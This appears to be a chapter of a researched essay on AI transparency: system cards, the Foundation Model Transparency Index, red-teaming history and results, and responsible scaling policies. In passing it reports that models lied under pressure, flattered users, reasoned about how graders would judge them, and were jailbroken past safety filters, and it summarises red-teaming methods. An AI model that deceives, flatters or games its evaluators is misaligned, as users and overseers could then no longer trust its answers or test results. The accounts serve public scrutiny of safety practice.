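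Labs later tied their cards to their safety frameworks, the published rules by which they test for dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that an internal advisory group had reviewed the test results and found that neither model reached the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Wan and colleagues, however, found the o3 card much sparser on policy enforcement than GPT-4's. In an addendum for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described new tests of how its models respond to users who show signs of psychosis, mania or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT. The flattering version of GPT-4o had raised similar concerns.

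The two names are now nearly interchangeable. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes itself as a model card in its introduction, and Google calls all of its documents model cards. The length varies much more than the name. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, runs to about 246 pages. Set against the 2019 template, it looks like this:

| 2019 template | Claude Opus 4.8 card, 2026 | Outcome |
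|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and a support link; no size or architecture in the introduction | Partly kept |
| Intended use | General strengths, such as software engineering; a separate Usage Policy lists prohibited uses | Mostly moved elsewhere |
| Factors | Language, type of task, and whether safeguards are switched on | Changed |
| Metrics | Separate measures for dozens of tests | Kept and expanded |
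| Evaluation data | Public benchmarks and in-house tests | Kept and expanded |
| Training data | A paragraph naming broad sources, and another on the company's web crawler | Kept in outline |
| Quantitative analyses by group | A bias benchmark and results on multilingual tests | Mostly dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Long sections on misuse, child safety, mental health and political even-handedness | Kept and expanded |
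| Caveats and recommendations | Caveats in the summary and in individual assessments | Kept, but scattered |

Most of the document has no counterpart in the template. Anthropic spends 36 pages on evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, but assesses the overall danger from all its models in separate Risk Reports. It spends another 73 pages on whether the model has unwanted tendencies, using tests of its behavior and some analysis of its internal activity. The model's possible welfare takes up 37 pages and its capabilities 44. Mitchell and colleagues were writing about models that detect smiles and score comments, so they did not need to ask whether a model would undermine a rival company's research.

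The central demand of 2019, that developers report how well a model serves people of different ages, sexes and races, has been met least. The table of contents lists no section on it. About two pages cover BBQ, the bias benchmark that other researchers found partly tests reading comprehension. BBQ measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes, not whether it works equally well for everyone. About five pages on multilingual performance come closest to the original idea.

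### Scoring what companies disclose

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to try to measure whether the industry as a whole has become more open, which one card can't show. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that others can build products on. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition, which scored 10 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. No company scored above 54, and the average was 37.

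In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor, computing power and energy. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and with what effects. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

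The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40.69 in December 2025. Neither change is a clean measure of openness, because the method also changed. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and much of the improvement came from facts that companies first published in those reports. The 2025 list had 55 new indicators, 36 revised ones and only nine that stayed the same. Some standards also rose. For example, a company no longer earned a point for saying that its language model can generate text.

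The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' own summary, notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index and all landed in the bottom half. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell roughly six points, from about 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, compared with a fall of 17 in the headline figures. About two-thirds of the apparent decline therefore comes from scoring a different set of companies.

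| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who prepared the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index researchers |

Even in these comparisons, the scores reflect changes in both the companies' conduct and the questions, so Meta's fall from 60 to 31 does not mean that it withdrew half of what it used to publish. Anthropic's and Mistral's scores may also have dropped because there was no company report, which can reveal facts that the researchers could not have found. But harder questions don't fully explain the declines, because IBM's and Writer's scores rose on the same questions.

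The most convincing evidence of a decline comes from specific facts that companies used to disclose and no longer do. Meta's technical report for Llama 2 listed the categories of harmful request the company had considered. Wan and colleagues found nothing similar for Llama 4, which had no technical report. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

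Companies disclosed the least about the makeup of their training data, earning an average of 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing power and 29% for impact on society. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key environmental information. Google, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size and architecture.

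Companies are more forthcoming about test results, but outsiders can do little with them. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only four evaluated risks before release and reported the results when the model came out. Only IBM published enough for others to reproduce its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or had already seen the answer.

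Companies give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic cited the need to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google argued that exact computing figures, combined with other details, could help rivals and malicious actors reverse-engineer its models. These concerns are plausible for some indicators but less so for others.

A developer's score seems to depend partly on who its customers are. The three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of a model's risk when they build it into a product and so have reason to ask how it was made. Mitchell and colleagues had counted on roughly this incentive. The frontier labs, which also serve the general public, face less of this pressure. Wan and colleagues suggest that the major companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim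 for a high one.

The index counts disclosures regardless of whether what they reveal is reassuring. A company earns one point each for reporting its water use and its risk evaluations, though the evaluations matter far more when deciding whether to release a model.

### Three releases without a card

In July 2023 several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish a report with every major public release that was more powerful than the best existing models. In Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and others also promised to be open about their models' capabilities and risk assessments.

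Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a model card and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins." On April 2, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, and explained in it that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. The detailed report appeared in late June.

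Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the six pages "meager." Google told Fortune that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate." In August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model. The dispute depends on whether a preview counts as a release. If it doesn't, Google published a short card early, but if it does, members of the public used the company's most capable model for three weeks without a card and for about three months without a full report.

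OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, also without a card, and did not plan to write one. A spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model," according to a TechCrunch report reprinted by AllSides (2025). OpenAI's reasoning systems, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. The explanation fits the White House promise, which covered only models that advanced the state of the art, but that wording leaves much to the company's judgment. GPT-4.1 beat some of OpenAI's existing models at programming, and a safety report would have been as useful to developers who built on it as to anyone else.

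xAI gave no explanation at all. It presented Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, in an hour-long demonstration, the day after an earlier Grok had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler." According to Axios, Elon Musk and the team did not mention the episode during the demonstration. The company did not answer questions about a card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

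xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. It has seven pages of text, and they contain information that would have mattered in July. Grok 4 answered 60% to 71% of the text questions correctly on a test of virology troubleshooting, depending on the version, while human experts score 22%. It also gave dishonest answers in 43% of cases on a test that pressures models to lie. xAI reported that it had installed filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. But the card describes the product available in August, so it doesn't establish which of these safeguards were in place when the public first got access.

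The record since then is mixed. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day the model came out, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for many later models. In July 2026 Forkast, a trade publication, implied that xAI had released Grok 4.5 without documentation like OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 is dated August 12, and its contents begin with coding benchmarks. Five days later xAI issued a revision that corrected results on several tests, including those for self-harm and honesty.

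### A fuller safety report, or a more selective one

There is a good case that the card has grown into a real safety report. The 2019 template would be a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use and no short list of affected groups. The new sections cover serious dangers that the old card omitted. They also include unfavorable findings that a marketing department would probably have left out. Anthropic reported that, without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor in several settings. One was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. Anthropic also reported "concerning hints" that the model reasons about how graders will judge its answers. Two outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, contributed their own tests.

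The opposing case is that disclosure has moved from facts outsiders could use to results the company chose to show. The smile detector's card described the data the detector came from and the people it failed for, while a 2026 card covers much more of the developer's own tests and conclusions but little about the data. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 4.8 evaluations itself and decided which ones to run and how to describe them.

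Cards also describe a model at release, before most of its effects have occurred. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed what 13 organizations publish about those effects. The nonprofit found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI, but still can't tell how common harms and serious incidents are. It also warned that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information to private recipients. A regulator may need details that are too dangerous to publish, but customers choosing a model and people harmed by one can't read a confidential filing.

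Each account is right about a different part of the card. The added safety sections look like learning, because they respond to abilities that earlier models did not have. The loss of group results and training data details is harder to explain as learning. Anthropic notes that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, so the concern behind the 2019 proposal still applies. Secrecy about data has commercial and legal advantages, and Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason for it. Lack of space doesn't explain the missing group results, since a 246-page document has room for a table of them. Readers can now learn more from the card about whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but less about whether it will work for them.

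### Whether a card can hold up a launch

A card does not specify in advance what a company must do about a bad result. The company's safety framework may do so, but the card only reports the result, which is all Mitchell and colleagues designed it to do.

Nobody outside management can use a card to force a lab to act either. Journalists, researchers and 60 lawmakers complained about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google kept to its own schedule. Criticism may have led xAI to publish its card sooner, though the company never said so. Some governments have since required parts of this disclosure by law, which could give outsiders more influence.

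Outsiders can check some of what a card contains. They can run public benchmarks on a released model and compare one card with the next to spot omissions. The correction logs in recent Anthropic and xAI cards also help. Outsiders usually can't repeat the in-house tests or inspect the training data, and they can't see which results the company left out.

System cards have placed only a small burden on companies so far. Writing a 246-page card takes skilled people a good deal of time, and unflattering results can embarrass a company or help a competitor. But the lack of a card did not stop launches in the spring and summer of 2025, when Google and xAI each released a model before its card was ready and OpenAI released one for which it planned no card.

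## Red-teaming, from simulated adversary to routine test

Many of the results in a system card come from red-teaming, a practice much older than AI. An organization that wants to know how its plans could fail asks someone to think and act like its opponent. The US military used the term as early as the 1960s, when a red team played the Soviet Union in simulations and a blue team played the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion.

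Computer security specialists borrowed red-teaming from the military. Their red teams stage a realistic attack on a whole organization and may combine hacking, physical break-ins and attempts to deceive the staff. The defenders often don't know an exercise is under way, because it also tests whether they notice an attack and how they respond. *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, an essay by a developer of AI testing tools, contrasts this with a penetration test, in which testers look for weaknesses in an agreed part of a system, usually with the defenders' cooperation.

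A red team in this older sense is separate from the people it tests, imitates a realistic adversary and is largely free to choose where to attack. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier specialists' warning that red-teaming "is not an audit." If people treat it as one, they may reveal less about their weaknesses.

### Testing language models by machine and by hand

AI developers had their own reasons to test their systems against simulated adversaries. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse of its chatbot Tay, but it overlooked one that users exploited in 2016 to provoke Tay into sending racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft then withdrew the chatbot.

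*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, automated the search for such oversights. One language model wrote questions, and the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, answered them. A third model, trained to recognize offensive text, judged the answers. Of half a million questions, none written by a person, 18,444 (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

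They then used reinforcement learning to reward the question writer for each offensive reply. In the most aggressive version, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it kept exploiting one weakness. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, like the one used for InstructGPT, kept the questions more varied but made them less effective. The method also misses any harm that the model judging the answers can't recognize. Perez and colleagues offered the technique as a complement to human testers, who tended to find different faults.

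Later that year Anthropic published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), an experiment with human testers. In it, 324 American crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At each turn the assistant gave two replies, and the worker chose the more harmful one. The workers made 38,961 attacks, and Anthropic released the data.

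The researchers also used the workers' choices to train a model that scores replies for harm, much like the reward models used in learning from human feedback. They used this model to build two safer assistants. One generated 16 replies and showed the worker only the two that scored as least harmful. The researchers trained the other by reinforcement learning to produce replies that scored as less harmful.

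Larger versions of the assistant trained by reinforcement learning were harder to attack, while size made no clear difference for the others. The assistant that filtered its replies was generally the hardest to attack, partly because it gave evasive answers. The most useful result was that a simpler safeguard made little difference against people trying to get around it. This safeguard, a set of sample conversations that prompted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, had looked effective in Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions.

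Ganguli and colleagues reported several weaknesses in their experiment. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Most of them earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, so some saved time by repeating one formula with small changes. Nobody attacked the model's ability to write code. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had worked, with an agreement score of 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some answers, such as those about weapons, required expertise to judge. The researchers listed basic questions the field had not settled, including who should do the testing and what counts as success. They also warned that most organizations have strong reasons not to share what they find.

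In both studies, researchers still thought like adversaries but narrowed the target from a whole organization to a model's replies. Anthropic also made red-teaming part of product development, because each successful attack could become training data. This made red-teaming easy for a lab to adopt, for much the same reason as feedback training.

### A hacker convention and a White House promise

Red-teaming became a public event through DEF CON, a large hacker convention. The organizers of its AI Village had let visitors try to break image generators in 2022 and wanted to hold a bigger event. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, Anthropic's paper gave them something to show skeptics, and they switched from images to text. After ChatGPT came out, people began posting its failures online. The organizers promised to coordinate disclosure with the labs, but the labs' lawyers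 and communications staff expected more of the same trouble from them. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel the event.

Austin Carson, founder of SeedAI, which works to widen access to AI, helped revive the plan with a trial event for students. The White House science office took an interest, and the labs came back. In the negotiations, the organizers agreed to hide which company had made each model and to wait six months before disclosing what people had found.

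In August 2023, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Contestants submitted 2,702 results for grading. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* gives the share that graders accepted:

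| What contestants tried to obtain | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| False legal information | 45% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| An excuse for human rights violations | 20% |

One well-known trick failed in all 580 attempts. The models were much worse at noticing a false assumption. When a contestant asked how Qatar being the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, a chatbot praised the country's large reserves of high-quality ore, although Qatar is not a significant producer. This suggested that ordinary users could get false answers without attacking the model. But the percentages don't show how often the models fail in normal use, because contestants chose which results to submit.

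The contest let the public test the models, but the data didn't identify the vendors, which limited what anyone could learn about a particular company and protected the labs from comparison. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied products with additional filters. The official report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), criticized the labs' usual closed-door testing because a model's creators also define and run the checks on it.

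A month before the contest, seven companies made red-teaming the first of eight voluntary commitments to the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the dangers they agreed to test for, including help with weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and social bias. The companies also promised to involve independent experts and publish the results of adversarial testing. Most already did internal red-teaming, as KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted, but this was the first time they had all agreed to let outsiders test their systems before release. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* noted that the commitments didn't specify who would hold the companies accountable.

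In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that mentioned red-teaming eight times. It required companies building the most advanced systems to report their test results to the government. The order defined red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws, "often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers of AI." A security specialist would consider this closer to a penetration test than to a red-team exercise. The government later rescinded the order, but the companies' commitments remained.

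### How the companies scored

Nine more companies signed later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched the 16 companies' own publications for evidence that they had met each one. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

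Three of the indicators cover red-teaming, and the average for these was only 35%.

| Indicator | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| External red-teaming | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| Testing of all the risks listed in the commitments | Anthropic, OpenAI |

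Six companies, including Apple and IBM, earned none of the three points. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, so a zero means the researchers found too little public evidence, and these companies may still have tested their models. Some signatories also build few large models of their own, so the commitments suited them poorly. But the companies had promised to disclose their red-teaming procedures, so the lack of disclosure still counts against them.

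The average also doesn't show the difference between the frontier labs and the rest. Anthropic and OpenAI earned all three points, and Google and Meta earned two each. But the scores don't measure how thorough the testing was, since a company could earn the point for external red-teaming whether its experts had a weekend or six months.

Another of the 30 indicators is whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams by giving them enough resources or authority to deal with risks. Only Google, which had built safety assessments into its pre-launch process, and Inflection earned the point. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the best red-teaming scores, did not, so the public evidence did not show that their safety staff could act on what the testers found.

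### Months of testing, then days

Feffer and colleagues looked at six exercises: the DEF CON contest and tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two versions of Claude. They found little agreement on what red-teaming is. Some developers asked testers to examine a specific danger, such as a threat to national security, while others asked them to find anything harmful. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task and tended to stick to harmful outputs that were easy to provoke. Experts had far more freedom. OpenAI and Anthropic each described red-teaming that lasted six or seven months before a release.

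The developers published examples of harmful behavior in only three of the six cases, and a full set of attacks in only one, Anthropic's 2022 experiment. None gave the complete cost. They often left out the details of their fixes, so readers couldn't tell whether the faults testers found were still there. Feffer and colleagues accept that some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of working attacks helps attackers. They see less excuse for withholding costs or the dangers that nobody tested for.

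In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its release. The newspaper also reported that testers often examined an earlier version of a model than the one released to the public.

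OpenAI disputed that its testing had become careless. It said that automation and other improvements had made its evaluations more efficient, that it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks, and that the earlier versions were basically identical to the released ones. This could be true, since a machine can repeat in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, and a company that has tested several similar models knows where to look. But automation speeds up the search for known kinds of failure, and the tester had said of GPT-4 that people needed time to discover unknown ones. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by running the short and the long process on the same model and publishing what each one missed.

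The table compares a traditional security exercise with what the labs have done.

| | Security red team | Red-teaming at a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A team that plays the attacker, often without the defenders' knowledge | Employees, invited experts, crowdworkers and other models, with the developer's cooperation |
| For how long | As long as a realistic attack requires, often weeks | From under an hour per task to several months; by 2025, reportedly days for some testers |
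| On what | The organization's live defenses, including its staff | Usually one model, sometimes without its safeguards and sometimes in an earlier version |
| With what power | Reports to the organization's leaders | Reports to the developer, which decides on release |

The last row shows less of a decline than the others because military and security red teams only advise, and their commanders or clients can ignore them. The main things the labs have given up are surprise and broad scope. A security team might find that a company's staff overlook an attack for a month, which testers can't learn by sending prompts to a model.

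### A borrowed word and what it promises

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, think the change in meaning is dangerous. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that AI companies and safety organizations have taken over the terms of safety engineering and stripped them of their meaning. Engineers who assess a nuclear plant or an aircraft start with a level of risk that society has accepted for that use, then collect evidence that the system stays below it. Under one common standard, the strictest grade of protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

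In AI red-teaming, testers look for harmful outputs and the developer patches the model, but nobody has said how many failures would be too many or in what setting. Khlaaf and Myers West say the closest equivalent in engineering is stress testing, which checks how a system behaves at the edges of its intended use. They worry that officials will recognize the term "red-teaming" and assume that a model has met a standard they already know. That mistake could be deadly if a military then relies on the model to choose targets.

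The best reply comes from the essay on security theater, whose writer has sold automated tools as red-teaming and admits to having helped create the confusion. The writer points out that security specialists also adapted the term, which they took from the military, and that the AI version keeps the central idea of adopting an adversary's point of view. On this view, the word is harmless, and the problem arises when a company runs a stock list of prompts, produces an attractive report and says that it has red-teamed its product.

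This answers the complaint about vocabulary but not the one about assurance. The history doesn't suggest a deliberate takeover. Ganguli and colleagues described their doubts at length and asked other researchers to help set standards. A single acceptable failure rate is also hard to set for a chatbot that people use for everything from recipes to legal advice. But a company that offers a model for a specific dangerous use could set one, and Khlaaf and Myers West are right that red-teaming can't replace it. Feffer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from within computer science. They consider red-teaming valuable but say presenting it as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater."

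CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains why the assurance is weak (CSET, 2025). Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. Suppose that one prompt in 100,000 sets off a serious failure. A tester who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 90% chance of missing it, or (1 − 0.00001)^10,000. A service that handles 100 million prompts a day would fail about a thousand times daily. Skilled testers do better than chance, but nobody can say how much better.

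### Faults that testers found and developers fixed

The argument for red-teaming is that it finds problems. In all six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, it revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming led to safeguards that measurably reduced harm, although some attacks still worked.

Human and automated testing can also work together, as they did in a later example from Anthropic. In early 2025 the company described a pair of filters that screen users' requests and a model's answers for dangerous material. It had invited people to look for a single method that would get the filtered model to answer ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 hours, 183 participants found none. But the filters also refused too many harmless requests, so the company built a lighter version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written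 attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% with them. Anthropic then opened a demonstration to the public, and within days someone found a method that got past every level.

The automated test let Anthropic compare two designs on thousands of attacks, which would have been slow and expensive with people, but it didn't predict what a determined person would come up with. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, 2024) reached similar conclusions from a larger set of systems: automation covers more of the possible dangers, people remain crucial, and red-teaming differs from running a safety benchmark.

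Outsiders have also changed what a developer tells the public about its model. At DEF CON in 2024, 495 hackers examined OLMo, a language model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how the organizers shifted their focus from single prompts, as in earlier contests, to the process of reporting flaws in one model. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that a panel from OLMo's safety program ruled on changes to the model's documentation and paid hackers who showed that a change was needed. This was closer to how software companies handle security flaws, and it gave outsiders a way to submit their findings for review. The panel still belonged to the developer, though, and the Allen Institute doesn't face a frontier lab's commercial pressures.

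### Who can act on a finding

The White House commitments required companies to test and report, but set no consequence for a bad result. Feffer and colleagues propose that developers state an acceptable level of risk before an exercise and, afterward, say who is responsible for the fixes. Some labs have since used their safety frameworks to require safeguards when tests produce certain results, and red-teaming provides some of the evidence.

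Testers can't stop a release themselves. Feffer and colleagues suspect that a conflict of interest may keep employees from ever recommending that a model be blocked, while outsiders who might recommend it can't enforce it. None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold a model. The researchers drew this small sample from public reports, and some of the models were already in use. But OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to release the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its expert testers' doubts fits the same pattern.

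Anyone can probe a model after its release, so outsiders can catch some faults that a lab missed or left unrepaired. They can rarely check the lab's own red-teaming. A statement that experts tested a model for a certain danger means little unless the lab also reports how long they had, which version they tested and what problems remained. Independent evaluators sometimes learn more, but on terms that the lab sets.

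Red-teaming requires experts' time, which is expensive, and the safeguards that accompany it can require more computing. Anthropic estimated that its lighter filters added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. The months of testing before GPT-4 may also have delayed its release, though OpenAI could have used the same months for other work. Companies have mostly been willing to spend money on red-teaming and to add safeguards, which protect the product as well as the public. They find it harder to give up time before a launch, and OpenAI reportedly cut the time it spends on testing.

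## Responsible scaling policies and the promise to pause

Red-teaming can show that a model is dangerous, but the company still has to decide afterward what to do about it. In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who then worked in philanthropy, and ARC Evals (now METR), a nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities, proposed that AI companies write down in advance which test results would require which safeguards. They called such a document a responsible scaling policy. "Scaling" is the industry's word for training ever larger models. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023.

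A responsible scaling policy names a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, and the safeguards that a model at that level needs. If a model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready, the pause commitment requires the company to stop training or hold back the release until they are. A company whose models never reach a threshold never has to pause, so people who disagreed about how dangerous AI would become could support the same policy.

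Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and later led the rewrite of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalled three original goals for such policies: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He wrote that a voluntary pause was not a core goal, and that the policies could work without ironclad promises because a company would be embarrassed to miss a standard it had publicly linked to safety.

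METR's first explanation of responsible scaling policies already included an exception to the promise to pause. A company might continue if its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and the company had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe.

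### From threshold to safeguard

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic's early policies grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Ordinary models needed ASL-2, and models past the weapons threshold needed the stricter ASL-3.

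Staff first have to notice that a model is getting close to a dangerous level. Under the original policy, they tested at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training methods, and at least every three months. They also aimed for a sixfold safety margin, so if a model would become dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, the tests should give a warning at 10. A model at 9 units would pass, and the next test, at 36, would set off the warning before the model reached 60. Any model that passes is below one-sixth of the dangerous level, so a fourfold increase can take it to two-thirds of that level at most.

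In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reports that during the first year, one of its sets of evaluations was not designed to provide the fixed margin, and its staff could not confidently predict the margin with the techniques they had. They also finished one round of testing three days late and left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates.

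The safeguards have to be ready if the tests give a warning. Anthropic planned four layers against misuse: controlling who gets access, filtering requests and answers in real time, using a cheap model to flag suspicious conversations for a stronger model to examine, and quickly patching newly discovered ways around the safeguards. To prevent theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it planned many measures, including requiring more than one person's approval for access. The policy called for a pause until the required safeguards were in place.

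In practice, test results did not clearly show whether a model had crossed the risk threshold. Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement of version 3.0 that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not prove that an amateur could build a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had switched on ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

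### About a dozen frameworks

OpenAI published its own version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. By early 2026, 11 companies besides Anthropic had adopted one, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have drawn on the frameworks in their laws.

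Anthropic had hoped for this imitation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls it a "race to the top," and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way it works. When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for talent rewards labs for having a safety framework, but perhaps not for making it strict.

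The frameworks have much in common. A company lists the dangers it will watch for, usually including help with biological weapons and hacking. It sets thresholds, explains how it will test for them, and describes safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model. The frameworks differ most in what the company must do when the safeguards are not ready.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI removed the two lower levels, which mattered little because it could already release models rated low or medium. A model that reaches High now needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI made a bigger change when it stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. It moved persuasion to its rules for model behavior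 and its usage policies, so a finding that a model is dangerously persuasive no longer triggers anything under the framework.

OpenAI also added a clause that lets the company relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

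Google DeepMind went further in its February 2025 revision. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. Meta's framework, published the same month, requires the company to stop development only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe that Meta has identified. The rule may therefore not cover a model that adds to a danger other tools already pose.

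### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic kept its pause commitment for longer than OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept theirs free of broad conditions about rivals, and its revisions are the easiest to follow because it publishes a log of them. The main clauses changed like this:

| Clause | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 (October 2024 to May 2025) | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 (February to July 2026) |
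|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause training or delay release if safeguards fall behind | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Delay promised in two situations, both defined by competitors |
| Exception for competition | An "extreme emergency" | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | No longer needed |
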